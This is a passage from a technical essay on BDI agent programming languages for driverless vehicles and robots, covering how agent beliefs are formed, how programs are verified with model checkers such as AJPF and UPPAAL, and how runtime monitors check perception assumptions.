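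The languages also differ in how they choose when several plans apply. Gwendolen takes the first one in the file. Alves, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, relied on this in a simulated driverless taxi, which has plans for avoidable obstacles, harsh conditions such as ice, and unavoidable obstacles. If the taxi meets an unavoidable obstacle in harsh conditions, it uses the plan for the obstacle because that plan comes earlier in the file. Jason also goes by file order unless the programmer replaces its selection function, and Logan, in *An Agent Programming Manifesto*, notes that the replacement has to be written in Java, an ordinary programming language. GOAL may pick any of the actions its rules allow.

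| | Jason (AgentSpeak) | GOAL | Gwendolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a goal ends | When its plan finishes | When the agent believes it achieved | For `achieve` goals, when the agent believes it achieved |
| Choice between applicable plans | First in the file, or a Java function | Any that apply | First in the file |
| Tools | A mature platform, with companion tools for modelling environments and organisations | Built-in tests and a choice of logic for storing beliefs | A model checker, AJPF, that runs on the agent program itself |
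| What an investigator needs besides the beliefs and goals | The exact program file and any Java selection function | The action actually chosen | The exact program file |

GOAL's decisions are the easiest to read individually, because each follows from the agent's beliefs and goals at that moment. But when several rules apply, rerunning the program with the same beliefs may produce a different action. A Gwendolen or Jason agent may be acting on a choice it made several cycles earlier, so an investigator has to find when it made that choice. Logan also criticises Jason for giving programmers no built-in way to retrieve an agent's current intentions (the plans it has selected for its goals), which makes it harder for an agent to report them.

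Gwendolen is the most suitable of the three for a car whose decisions may have to be explained after a collision, mainly because engineers can check the same program that the car runs.

### From sensor readings to beliefs

Dennis and colleagues call the software that turns sensor data into beliefs such as `way_clear` an abstraction engine. In their satellites, it turns readings such as a fuel pressure of 65.3 into beliefs such as `broken(x)`, meaning that thruster `x` is broken. It also turns the agent's instructions into commands for the control system. Because programmers write these conversions explicitly, engineers can read the code and list every belief that could reach the agent from the sensors.

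Suppose the engine in the invented car adds `way_clear` when no detected road user will reach the junction within five seconds. If the only road user is a van 78 metres away travelling at 13 metres per second, the engine adds `way_clear`, because the van will take six seconds to arrive. It doesn't do so for a cyclist 20 metres away travelling at 5 metres per second, who will arrive in four. The five-second threshold determines what counts as a safe gap, but it doesn't appear in any of the six plans.

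The engine could wrongly report that the way is clear for several reasons. The perception software may have missed the cyclist. It may have detected her with low confidence, so the engine discarded the detection. It may have underestimated her speed at 3 metres per second, which would put her almost seven seconds from the junction. The belief may have been left over from before she appeared. Or the engineers may have chosen too short a gap. These are failures by different people, but they all leave the agent with the same belief.

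Real programs use equally broad beliefs. In the taxi simulation, each square of the map is unknown, clear, or marked with one of three kinds of danger. An obstacle counts as unavoidable when the vehicle can't calculate a safe path round it, perhaps because of oncoming traffic. By the time the agent believes `unavoidable_obstacle`, other software has already ruled out steering round it, and the agent can only brake or hand over to a human.

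A more troubling example is the earlier taxi agent in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017). When it can't avoid a collision, it chooses the obstacle that would do the least damage, but it is told only whether damage to the vehicle would be low, moderate or high. The simulation contains only fixed obstacles, but on a real road a pedestrian would do less damage to a car than a wall would. A record that the agent chose "low damage" would then not show that the car had hit a person.

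The remedy is to give the agent beliefs about separate facts and let it draw the conclusion itself. Gwendolen has rules for this:

```
B way_clear :- B no_vehicle_near, B no_cyclist_near, B nobody_crossing;
```

The agent now believes `way_clear` only if it holds all three of the other beliefs. This division also fits the law better, because Schwammberger and Alves interpret the duty to look all around before emerging as covering driverless vehicles, other road users and pedestrians. An investigator could see at once that the agent had a false belief about cyclists. But each extra yes-or-no belief can double the number of combinations that a model checker has to search. Giving the agent every measurement would be excessive, and the distances and confidence figures can stay outside the agent as long as the car stores them with the belief they produced.

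### Mistakes that spoil later analysis

Programmers can easily write an agent that works well but whose decisions nobody can reconstruct. The most serious mistake is to put decisions into the ordinary code that the agent calls. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) notes that Gwendolen's actions are generally written in Java. If the Java code for `enter` measured the gap again and cancelled the entry when the gap was too small, the car would be safer, but plan 4 would no longer contain the real rule for entering. Dennis and colleagues' satellites have a mild form of this problem. The agent requests a route to its place in the formation, receives only the route's name and passes it on unexamined, so its beliefs don't show where the route goes. Other software can reasonably calculate the route, but a choice that matters legally should be in a plan.

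Dependence on file order is harder to notice. In the taxi program, the guard for harsh conditions doesn't rule out an unavoidable obstacle, so both guards can hold at once. An investigator who sees that both held can't explain the choice without the original file, and a programmer who reordered the plans could change the taxi's behaviour without editing any of them. The junction program avoids this problem because only one of its guards can hold at a time.

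Beliefs also need a recorded source. When the lifting robot in the rescue simulation receives a message from the searching robot, it adds the content to its own beliefs, so a human's reported position looks the same as one it sensed itself. The searching robot's beliefs about its own position are even less reliable, because its plans add the belief that it has reached a square before they call the action that moves it there. If the motors failed, the robot would still believe it had reached the square. Jason reduces this problem by marking each belief with its source, which may be perception, the agent itself or another named agent. Programmers in other languages can do the same by adding the source to the belief, as in `way_clear(camera)`.

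Even the spelling of a belief can matter. The taxi program as printed has plans for `unavoidable_obstacles`, but the list of possible beliefs and the properties to be checked use `unavoidable_obstacle`. This may only be a printing error, but in a running program these would be two different beliefs, and the taxi's emergency plan would never apply.

### Learned components inside the agent

Programmers can replace almost any part of a BDI agent with a component that learns from data. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys 98 papers that do so and sorts them by the part replaced. Of these, 81 concern how the agent represents its beliefs, how it plans, or both. Only three use learning to filter intentions, and none uses it to generate the options an agent considers. About half of the papers rely on language models. The survey includes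 many systems whose designers never called them BDI agents, so it overstates how often people add learning to programs written in languages such as Jason. It mentions lost transparency in places but doesn't measure it.

Machine learning reduces an agent's explainability least when it is used for sensing. Wei and Hindriks, for example, used a trained classifier to identify objects and passed the results to an agent written in GOAL. The agent's plans stay readable, and only how the classifier identifies objects is hidden. Agiollo and Omicini warn that neural networks can be overconfident, so turning their outputs into reliable beliefs is difficult.

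A learned component can also advise the agent. Montagna and colleagues connected a decision tree to a Jason agent. The tree's suggestion becomes one of the agent's beliefs, and the agent decides whether to follow it or rely on knowledge written by experts. An investigator can see the suggestion and whether the agent followed it, which makes this one of the better ways to use learning in an agent whose decisions may have to be explained.

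Much more is lost when a network's internal numbers replace the beliefs themselves. Agiollo and Omicini note that it is hard to extract knowledge from such models, so there may be no list of beliefs to read. Similarly, when goals and intentions exist only as numbers inside a network, nobody can check what the agent was committed to.

Agents can also use learning to choose between plans that people wrote. Singh and colleagues used decision trees to estimate how likely each plan was to succeed, and updated the trees as the agent gained experience. Each plan remains readable, but its guard no longer fully explains why the agent chose it. An investigator would also need the tree as it was when the agent made the choice.

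Most of the planning papers go further and use a model to write the plans, usually a language model that produces ordinary text. Such plans may be easy to read but are hard to verify, and only a few of the systems write them in a formal notation. The program that engineers check before release would also not contain the plan that the agent later follows.

Finally, a few systems use a trained model to judge whether the agent has reached its goal. In the junction program, a model that wrongly output `across` would make the agent drop its goal in the middle of the road. The plans would show why the agent had dropped the goal, but not why it believed it was across.

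Agiollo and Omicini are concerned that only 25 of the 98 systems can update their models while in use, because a fixed model becomes less accurate as conditions change. That is a good reason to keep training a car's perception, but each update makes it harder to reconstruct an old decision unless the manufacturer keeps every version.

### Why few developers use these languages

Logan's 2016 manifesto starts from the fact that developers were already building driverless vehicles and other autonomous systems, but not in agent programming languages. A 2008 survey by Dignum and Dignum covered 25 projects, of which at most 24% used a BDI language. Müller and Fischer's 2014 survey found 46 mature applications of agent technology. Only 10% clearly used a BDI platform, and in every case it was JACK, a commercial product. These figures are old and the samples small, but both surveys suggest that only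 a minority of agent projects used BDI languages or platforms.

Logan's explanation is that the languages do too little. Nearly all of them offer the same two features: choosing a ready-made plan according to events and beliefs, and trying another plan when one fails. Programmers can get both in an ordinary language with slightly more work, so a new one isn't worth learning. The harder problems include which intention to pursue next, what to do when two intentions conflict, and when to give up a goal. A taxi agent, for example, might have to decide whether to accept a fare to the suburbs when it expects more passengers in the centre. The languages mostly leave such problems to the programmer, who often has to solve them in Java. Most languages give each intention a turn. The junction program would need to avoid this if it had one intention to drive on and another to brake.

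Logan also thinks rival technology is catching up. Mainstream tools for handling streams of events can now do much of what belief-triggered plans do. Ready-made plans once had an advantage because computers were too slow to work out new ones in time, but by 2012 the best planning programs could solve over half of a set of competition problems in less than a tenth of a second. He wants agent programming languages to take over the hard decisions, and would judge an improvement by whether it spares the developer from programming something.

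Winikoff had instead recommended that researchers stop designing new languages and work on how groups of agents interact, which most applications needed. Logan replies that applications may concentrate on groups because the languages support individual agents so poorly. Hindriks called for better tools, easier use, and closer integration with other AI techniques. Logan doubts that poor tools are the main obstacle, pointing out that programmers adopted C++ because it made some applications much easier to write, even though its tools were then worse than those for the older C.

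Supporters of these languages can point to PRS, the 1980s system from which many of them descend. Robotics researchers still use it, and teams using it have taken first and second place in robot logistics competitions. The stronger reply is that the languages are meant to make decisions easier to explain and check. Fernandes and colleagues value a rational agent because it puts decision-making and responsibility in one component that engineers can analyse closely. Logan accepts that assurance, meaning evidence that a system will behave properly, is a valid concern, but leaves it outside the manifesto's scope. A competent programmer could write the six junction plans in Java quite quickly, but would find it much harder to show a court which beliefs had led the car to enter the junction, or to check every combination of beliefs before release.

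Logan's own remedy could even make decisions harder to read. If the platform chose which intention to pursue, developers would write less code, but part of the reason for each action would move from the plans into the platform.

The later survey suggests that the languages haven't caught up with machine learning either. Agiollo and Omicini found no frameworks for connecting advanced learned sensing to popular agent technologies such as Jason, and a driverless car would almost certainly need one. They also criticise the tendency to drop concepts such as beliefs and intentions because a trained model seems to work without them.

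Logan is probably right about why developers stay away from agent programming languages. Developers have to learn an unfamiliar language, while most of the benefit of readable decisions goes to investigators, regulators and people who are hurt. Better features might attract some developers, but a requirement to explain decisions would be a much stronger reason to switch.

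## Proving before release that the program follows the rules

Engineers can run an agent through thousands of simulated drives and still miss a mistake that appears only after an unusual sequence of events. A model checker searches every sequence the engineers allow for. Most model checkers work on a simplified model of the program, which someone has to write separately, so they can miss a mistake that exists only in the real code.

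Dennis and colleagues use a tool called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which runs the agent program itself. It extends Java PathFinder, a NASA tool for checking programs written in Java. Gwendolen's interpreter is a Java program, so AJPF can run it with the agent's plans loaded. The search works like this:

1. The agent runs until it reaches a point where more than one thing could happen, such as a percept arriving or not arriving.
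2. AJPF saves the agent's state and follows one of the possibilities.
3. At each new state, AJPF tests the property. If the property fails, AJPF stops and returns the run that led there as a counterexample.
4. When a run ends or reaches a state that AJPF has already explored, AJPF goes back to a saved state and follows another possibility.

If AJPF runs out of possibilities without finding a counterexample, the property holds in every run it was set to search.

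For the search, engineers replace the sensors and controls with a small stand-in program that only passes percepts and messages to the agent. Dennis and colleagues worked out which percepts to include by reading the code of the satellites' abstraction engine.

### Properties about beliefs and choices

Linear temporal logic can express "always" and "eventually", but it has no operators for what an agent believes or wants. AJPF's property language adds five:

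| Operator | When it is true |
|---|---|
| B *f* | *f* follows from the agent's beliefs |
| G *f* | *f* is one of the agent's goals |
| I *f* | *f* is one of the agent's goals, and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| A *f* | *f* was the last action that changed the agent's surroundings, and this agent took it |
| P *f* | *f* is a percept that currently holds in the agent's surroundings |

A car that has the goal of crossing a junction but no applicable plan does not have the intention to cross, so G *across* is true and I *across* is false.

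For the car in the invented collision, the engineers' main property would be:

□ (A *enter* → B *way_clear*)

The formula means that the car enters the junction only if it believes the way is clear. The junction program satisfies this at the moment of entry, because the plan for entering requires that belief and entering is the plan's first step. But by the definition in the table, A *enter* stays true until the agent takes another action. The car loses the belief *way_clear* as soon as it leaves the line, so the formula could be false just after a lawful entry. The engineers would have to restrict the property to the moment of entry.

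The language also cannot express "for every square on the map". Dennis and colleagues had to list all nine squares in the formula to show that a rescue robot would visit all of a three-by-three grid.

### How large the search becomes

Dennis and colleagues wrote an adaptive cruise control agent, which manages a car's speed on a motorway. It receives four yes-or-no percepts: whether the car is a safe distance behind the one in front, whether it is at the speed limit, whether the driver is accelerating and whether the driver is braking. These have 16 possible combinations at each step. If any combination can follow any other, three steps produce 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 possible sequences. Ten percepts would produce 1,024 combinations at each step and more than a billion sequences over three steps.

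AJPF can often avoid most of this work because many sequences leave the agent in the same state, and AJPF explores each state only once. In the junction study by Alves and colleagues, it explored 703 states and reached an already explored state 201 times.

Engineers can also rule out combinations of percepts that make no sense. The junction program has six percepts, which give 64 combinations. Only 10 remain if the car is always in exactly one position and receives *way_clear* only at the line. But each exclusion relies on an assumption that a fault could make false. Dennis and colleagues kept the case where the driver brakes and accelerates at once. A driver is unlikely to do this, but a faulty sensor could report it.

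They made a less obvious simplification when checking the satellites. To keep the search small, they treated reasoning as instantaneous, so percepts could change only when the agent took an action. In the junction program, this simplification would hide the mistake of swapping the two steps of the plan for entering. On the road, a cyclist could appear during the cycle that the agent spends deleting *looked*. Deleting a belief doesn't count as an action in the search, so percepts couldn't change during that cycle and the faulty program would pass. Engineers could let percepts change in every cycle, but the search would be much larger.

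### From bad outcomes to bad choices

The usual way to state a safety property is □ ¬*bad*, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. To prove this for a car, engineers would need a model of the road, the weather, the brakes and everyone nearby. Dennis and colleagues replace it with a property of the agent:

□ B ¬*bad*

The agent must always believe that nothing bad is happening. In the same way, ◇ *good* becomes ◇ B *good*, so the agent must eventually believe that it has achieved something good. *Verifying autonomous systems* gives a related rule for choices:

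B (*p* → ◇ *bad*) → ¬I *p*

If the agent believes that achieving *p* will eventually lead to something bad, it doesn't intend *p*.

Nobody can model the real world completely. Dennis and colleagues add that even a good model contains many assumptions in its code, where the people relying on the proof may never notice them. They prefer to prove less and state each assumption openly.

*Verifying autonomous systems* points out that regulators certifying aircraft usually assume a pilot with the right information will act to keep the aircraft safe. They can't search through all the choices a pilot might make, but they can for an agent, so a proof about the agent's choices covers something that the safety case for a crewed aircraft assumes.

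The proof shows that the agent's choices fit its beliefs for every sequence of percepts in the search. It doesn't show that the beliefs are true or that the brakes work. It also doesn't cover percepts that nobody thought to include or the ordinary code that carries out an action, so the car in the invented collision could have passed every check.

Properties, like guards, should require a belief rather than the lack of one. Under two of Alves and colleagues' properties, a car entering the junction must not believe that the junction is busy or that a road user is there. A car with a dead camera could satisfy both. Another of their properties is much better because it requires the car to believe there is a safe gap and no road user.

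### Adding assumptions about the world

A regulator will still want to know whether the car enters only when there really is a gap. Engineers can answer this by combining the proof about the agent with a stated assumption about perception:

- **Proved of the agent:** □ (A *enter* → B *way_clear*). The car enters only if it believes the way is clear.
- **Assumed of perception:** □ (B *way_clear* → *gap*). Whenever the car believes the way is clear, there is a safe gap.
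- **Conclusion:** □ (A *enter* → *gap*). The car enters only when there is a safe gap.

In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers prove that one component behaves properly if certain assumptions about the rest of the system are true, then support those assumptions in other ways, such as road tests. A monitor can also check some assumptions while the car is driving. In the invented collision, the assumption about perception was false.

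For Dennis and colleagues' rescue robots, AJPF proved that if the searching robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will find a person who is there, the researchers had to assume that its sensors detect a person exactly when both are in the same square, that the robot is where it believes it is, and that the person stays still. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the robot and the person might never be in the same square at the same time. Anyone deciding whether to use the robot can therefore ask whether survivors are likely to move.

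The same reasoning works for several agents. AJPF checked the searching robot and the lifting robot separately. It verified that the searching robot always tells the lifting robot when it has found someone, and that the lifting robot, if it receives that message, eventually believes the person is free. If messages always arrive, it follows that whenever the searching robot finds someone, the lifting robot eventually believes that person is free. Checking the agents separately also takes much less work, because two agents with four yes-or-no percepts each have 16 × 16 = 256 joint combinations at each step, but only 16 + 16 = 32 when engineers check them one at a time.

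Dennis and colleagues also studied a lifting robot that keeps removing rubble until its sensors report the area clear. Because there might always be more rubble, they couldn't prove that the robot would ever believe the person was free, only that it would form the intention to free the person. The program by itself can guarantee only this weaker result.

The cruise control study used a proof about physics that already existed. Loos and colleagues had modelled cars with equations for position, speed and braking. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with physical motion, to prove that the cars don't collide if each follows certain limits on accelerating and changing lanes. Dennis and colleagues' agent had more to do than the cars in that model, because it tried to reach the speed limit and responded to the driver's pedals. AJPF proved that it still accelerated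 only when it believed the distance was safe:

□ (A *accelerate* → B *safe*)

A second version also followed the Highway Code's rules on keeping left and overtaking on the right. AJPF proved that this version changed lanes only when it believed it was safe. The two kinds of proof complement each other, but they rule out a real collision only if the car correctly calculates what is safe and moves as the equations predict.

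### Checking the junction rules twice

AJPF has no clocks, so it can't show how long a car waits. Alves and colleagues therefore checked their three junction rules in both the design and the program. They modelled the design as timed automata and checked it with UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks. Then they wrote the agent in Gwendolen and checked the program with AJPF.

| | Design, in UPPAAL | Program, in AJPF |
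|---|---|---|
| Properties checked | 18, all of which held | 12, all of which held |
| Example about entering | The car hasn't entered while a road user is crossing | If the car enters, it believes there is a safe gap and no road user |
| Example about waiting | A waiting car's clock reads between 1 and 5 | If the car waits, it believes a road user is there and the junction is busy |
| Time | At most 0.01 seconds | 6 to 10 seconds per property |

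The UPPAAL result about entering assumes perfect perception. It may seem stronger than the AJPF property because it is about road users and not just beliefs, but these road users exist only in the model, where the car always receives correct reports about them. The AJPF property explicitly depends on what the car believes.

The two checks are also only loosely connected. Alves and colleagues matched the parts of the design to the parts of the program by hand. The design's clocks have no counterpart in the program, so a proof that the design waits for the right time doesn't show that the program does.

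The junction is very simple. It has nine squares and one car, the model omits the car's speed and path, and the agent has no plans for avoiding a collision. The AJPF results cover a single layout, with one road user in the car's way and two out of it. They are good evidence that the method can work on road rules, but they provide little evidence of how a car would cope with a busy junction.

Two of the twelve AJPF properties may not test anything. Alves and colleagues intended them to show that the car selects the right rules after stopping or giving way. As printed, the formulas have no □ ("always") at the front, so they apply only to the start of a run. The car hasn't stopped or given way by then, so the "if" part is false and almost any program would pass. AJPF reports "no errors detected" whether a property passes for this reason or because the program behaves correctly. Engineers can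 guard against this by deliberately breaking the program and checking that the property then fails.

### Unmanned aircraft and the Rules of the Air

In *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues checked an agent against three of Britain's Rules of the Air, the regulations for pilots. An aircraft must turn right if another approaches head-on and there is a danger of collision. It must make all turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise. It must not taxi without permission.

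Webster and colleagues wrote the aircraft's decision-maker in three forms. Two were simple versions for the general model checkers SPIN and PRISM, and these took milliseconds to check. The third was a Gwendolen program with 36 plans, which AJPF took minutes or hours to check. They consider the extra time worthwhile because beliefs and intentions make complex behaviour easier to describe, and a counterexample shows what the agent believed when it broke the rule.

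The rules can conflict when an aircraft near an aerodrome meets another head-on. In the SPIN version, Webster and colleagues avoided this conflict by applying the left-turn rule only when nothing was approaching.

They then gave the Gwendolen agent some of a pilot's judgement. If the oncoming aircraft is already banking to its left, turning right makes a collision more likely, so the new agent turns left, which breaks the rule as written. Webster and colleagues replaced the property with three others, for an aircraft that intends to go right, one that intends to go left and one whose intention is unknown, and the agent satisfied all three. The change makes sense for safety, but it also means the engineers rewrote the rule so that their program would pass. A regulator should approve such an exception before anyone relies on the proof.

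A follow-up study used 23 properties, some from the Rules of the Air and others from interviews with experts about good piloting. Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, explain how they translated each rule and what they assumed. Three rules ended up as the same formula. One requires a right turn when aircraft meet head-on, another requires the commander to take all possible measures to avoid a collision, and the third bans flying dangerously close to other aircraft. The formula for all three is:

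□ (B *intruder_aircraft* → ◇ B *emergency_avoid*)

Webster and colleagues check that whenever the agent believes another aircraft is on a collision course, it will eventually believe that it has switched to emergency avoidance. The formula doesn't include turning right, because they assume that the route planner will do that. It also sets no deadline, so an agent that switched a minute too late would still pass. This is a reasonable property to check, but showing that the aircraft meets most of its legal duty still depends on the planner and on tests of how fast the system reacts.

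Rules about distance are harder to check. One rule bans flying within 500 feet of people, vehicles and structures, and Webster and colleagues apply the same limit to other aircraft. Their simpler check is whether the agent responds when a sensor warns that the limit is close. They also added distance and time to their model of the surroundings and proved that, in this model, the agent always stays at least 500 feet from an intruding aircraft. This is much closer to what the rule requires, but the proof depends on how well the model represents flight. They therefore propose comparing the model with detailed flight simulations and correcting the model where the two differ.

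### Mistakes that testing had missed

The satellite study is the best evidence that model checking is worth the trouble. Dennis and colleagues had already tested their agent in simulation, where a "gremlin" program broke hardware at chosen moments, and on physical equipment, where they could push the satellites off course by hand. AJPF then found cases that the plans didn't cover. In one, the agent had already abandoned a manoeuvre when it learned that another thruster had broken. In another, the agent had repaired a thruster, which then reported that it was broken again. Dennis and colleagues added plans for these cases.

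*Verifying autonomous systems* describes a stranger mistake by a satellite. If a leaking fuel line pushed the satellite off its path, it would have to fix the leak and work out a way back. If a message then told it to move somewhere else, its goals and plans could interact so that it tried to go to two places at once.

In all these cases, information arrived at an awkward moment. People writing tests tend to think of one fault at a time, and a simulation may never produce the combination that causes the failure. A car's agent could easily have similar problems, for instance if a cyclist appears while it is still finishing an earlier plan.

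The aircraft studies add a little to this evidence. Webster and colleagues deliberately changed their first agent so that it no longer put avoiding a collision ahead of navigation. The aircraft would start turning right to avoid another aircraft and then turn left to follow its route, and AJPF caught the error. This shows that the tool works, but the researchers already knew what they were looking for. In the follow-up study, AJPF found that one version of the agent broke a requirement. Webster and colleagues traced the cause, corrected the program and checked it again.

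### Where the search becomes too slow

Dennis and colleagues' results for the satellites show how quickly the work of proof grows. The last two rows of the table cover a coordinating agent, which assigns positions to the satellites but doesn't control one itself. All five results concern only what the agents believe.

| What AJPF checked | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite whose thrusters never fail reaches its position | 33 | 10 s |
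| A satellite with one thruster that can fail, but that it can always repair, reaches its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| A satellite with three thrusters that can fail reaches its position or believes a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| The coordinating agent never gives a satellite two positions at once | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| The coordinating agent gets the satellites from a square into a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

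The results that depend on planning, repairs or replies from the satellites also assume that these succeed. The time a check takes isn't proportional to the number of states. Checking the change of formation took almost as long as the check with three thrusters, with only a fifth as many states. Dennis and colleagues explain that some states take much more reasoning to produce than others.

They also wanted to prove that a satellite reaches its position even if all three thrusters can break and need repair. The formula needed extra assumptions for each thruster and became too large for AJPF to process in a reasonable time, so they allowed only one thruster to fail.

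These times come from a laptop with a two-core processor, and current machines are much faster. But over three steps, each additional yes-or-no percept multiplies the number of sequences by eight, so a computer eight times as fast lets the engineers include only about one more percept in the same time.

Researchers have had more success making the problem smaller. They can remove parts of the program that don't affect the property. They can also use AJPF to produce a model of the agent and pass it to a faster model checker such as SPIN, as Dennis and colleagues have tried. Kamali and colleagues divided the verification of a platoon, a line of driverless vehicles that travel close together. They used UPPAAL to check timing and AJPF to check the individual agents, then combined the results to draw conclusions about the whole platoon.

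Model checking is still limited by the size of the system being checked. In 2021, Alves and colleagues kept their junction to nine squares, partly because model checking works poorly on much larger grids. A car's agent can be simple enough to check if it makes few decisions and receives a few dozen carefully chosen percepts, most of which can't occur together, but not if it reasons about every vehicle on a busy street.

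### What a proof is worth when perception fails

Critics can reasonably say that proving the agent acts sensibly on its beliefs puts effort into the wrong component. If a driverless car hits a cyclist, its perception software may well have missed her, and such a proof wouldn't have prevented the collision.

*Verifying autonomous systems* argues that engineers should also measure how accurate the agent's beliefs are. This doesn't improve perception, but it gives the perception team something specific to measure, such as how often the car believes the way is clear when a cyclist is about to reach the junction.

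PRISM can calculate how such a number affects a whole journey. Webster and colleagues modelled a sensor that correctly detects an aircraft approaching head-on 95% of the time. The unmanned aircraft responded correctly on only 87% of the paths through the model, probably because a flight can include several encounters and missing one is enough to fail. With three encounters, for example, the chance of detecting every aircraft is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%.

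Proofs about beliefs can also cover how an agent recovers from an error. Dennis and colleagues' method includes false percepts and sudden changes, so it can show what happens when better information arrives. In the satellite example in *Verifying autonomous systems*, engineers cannot guarantee that the satellite will stay on its path, but they can show separately that its sensors will detect when it has drifted and that the agent will then intend to return. For the invented car, they could check that the agent brakes whenever it is in the junction and comes to believe there is a hazard. They would still need timing tests to show that it brakes soon enough.

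The objection is strongest when the agent's beliefs leave out something important. AJPF searched 25,465 states to prove that Fernandes and colleagues' taxi, when it can't avoid a crash, picks the obstacle that will damage it least. The proof would still hold if the taxi chose to hit a pedestrian, because the agent has no belief about whether an obstacle is a person, and more accurate sensors wouldn't add one.

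A regulator therefore shouldn't accept a proof about the agent as proof that the car is safe. Such a proof is still worth requiring, because it can reveal dangerous mistakes that tests miss and help investigators after a collision. If the car was running the version engineers had checked, and its record shows that it believed the way was clear, investigators can spend less time on the plan for entering and more on why that belief was false.

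## Putting the agent into a real machine

A verified agent can choose to enter a junction, but to move the vehicle it has to exchange messages with sensors, motors and a lot of software that nobody has proved correct. Those messages can arrive late, in the wrong order or not at all.

### Messages in and out

Many research robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a set of tools for connecting programs. Each program, called a node, can publish messages on a named topic for other nodes to read, or call a service that another node offers and usually wait for the reply.

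Gwendolen runs in Java, outside ROS. The Autonomy and Verification Network's *ROS-A* links the two, so an agent can receive percepts from some topics and publish commands on others. The link depends on Rosbridge, a tool designed for web applications. *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS* (2022) warns that this may slow it down and notes that nobody had compared its performance with that of the usual approach.

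Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, put a Gwendolen agent on a Scout Mini, a four-wheeled robot, for inspecting nuclear sites. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and the agent has a single plan, which stops it near an obstacle:

```
+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;
```

1. A laser scanner publishes its distance readings on a topic.
2. A Java program finds the shortest distance and, if it is under 5 centimetres, gives the agent the percept `too_close`.
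3. The agent carries out `stop_moving`, which publishes a stop message.
4. A node between the navigation software and the wheels replaces every speed command with zero.

AJPF proved that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. In the laboratory, the robot stopped every time the researchers moved an obstacle into its way, though they don't give the number of trials. In simulation, the agent intervened so often that the researchers had to adjust the navigation software.

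The proof does not show that the robot stops, because the plan adds the belief `stopped` without checking that it has. The property would hold even if the motors ignored the command. The rescue robot's plans likewise added beliefs about its position without checking them. The stand-in environment printed in the paper also supplies `stopped` at random but never supplies `too_close`. Unless some other code supplies `too_close`, the property holds trivially because the agent never receives that percept.

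### Late messages and silent failures

The safety requirement was for the robot to stop "immediately", but AJPF has no clocks, so Benjumea and colleagues had to prove instead that it would "eventually" stop. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 5 centimetres during a delay of a twentieth of a second. Only measurements on the real machine can show whether the whole chain of messages is fast enough.

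Delay also makes beliefs stale. If the invented car acts on a camera image that is 0.4 seconds old, a cyclist travelling at 5 metres per second has moved 2 metres since it was taken. If the perception software freezes, the agent could go on believing `way_clear` indefinitely. Engineers can prevent this by timestamping every percept and having the abstraction engine delete `way_clear` when the latest image is more than, say, 0.2 seconds old. They also have to stop a delayed "clear" message from replacing a newer one about a cyclist. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (2024), a tool for checking ROS programs while they run, can monitor the order of messages as well as their content, for both topics and services.

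Actions can fail without any report. A node that publishes a command on a topic gets no reply, so the agent goes on to its next step whether or not anything happened. A service does reply, but the reply may mean only that the controller accepted the command. A separate percept from the wheels or the position sensor is better evidence that the action happened. The junction program has such a percept for `enter`. If the car fails to move, perception keeps reporting `at_line`, and the agent looks round and tries again. The program has none for `brake`, so if the brakes failed, the agent would keep sending the same command.

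Engineers also have to decide what the robot should do when it hears nothing from the agent. On the Scout Mini, a node between the navigation software and the wheels passes on commands unless it receives a stop message. If the agent crashed or the link broke, the robot would carry on unsupervised. It would be safer for the agent to send an "all clear" several times a second and for the node to halt the robot when those messages stop.

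Benjumea and colleagues proved that, in a separate model of the node's Python code, the node sends only zero speeds while a stop is in force. In that model, a stop lasts until another message cancels it, whereas they describe the real node as letting the robot move again once no new stop messages arrive.

### Turning assumptions into monitors

The proof that the car enters only when there is a gap depends on an assumption about perception. Engineers can rarely prove such an assumption. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) calls this infeasible for a neural network, because the network is too complex and its sensors and surroundings are too hard to model. It proposes monitoring the network's outputs while the system runs. The junction program's main assumptions could become monitors like these:

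| Assumption | What the monitor checks | What the car does if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The car is in exactly one position | Perception reports one position, never none or two | A backup controller stops the car, since without a position none of the six plans applies |
| `way_clear` arrives only at the line | The percept never arrives anywhere else | The abstraction engine discards it |
| Each action finishes before the next cycle | Sensors confirm the action within a time limit | The car stays at the line or, if braking failed, uses its backup brakes |
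| If the car believes the way is clear, there is a gap | A second sensor detects nobody whom perception left out | The agent loses `way_clear` and looks again |

The last one is the hardest to build. Suppose the engineers assume that perception always reports a cyclist within 20 metres. The monitor can't compare the reports with the real road, because the car knows about the road only through its sensors. It needs a second source, such as a radar that works separately from the cameras. The monitor can then check this formula, in which the diamond has a time limit:

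□ (*radar_object_within_20m* → ◇≤0.2s *road_user_reported*)

Whenever the radar detects a moving object within 20 metres, the camera software must report a road user within 0.2 seconds. A cyclist at 5 metres per second covers 1 metre in that time. If no report comes, the abstraction engine deletes `way_clear`, so the plan for entering can't apply. A false alarm, perhaps from a rolling bin, only makes the car wait a little longer at the line. But if both the radar and the camera miss the cyclist, there is no alarm.

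The 20-metre distance is also too short for the car's five-second gap. A cyclist 22 metres away at 5 metres per second will arrive in 4.4 seconds, but perception could miss her without breaking the assumption. The distance would have to be at least 25 metres for cyclists at that speed and 50 metres for those travelling twice as fast. In the invented collision, the monitor could have raised no alarm even if it was working correctly.

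Monitors can have faults too. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2016) that input often passes through a software library that changes its format before the monitor reads it. They therefore verify before release that an alarm from the monitor corresponds to a broken assumption.

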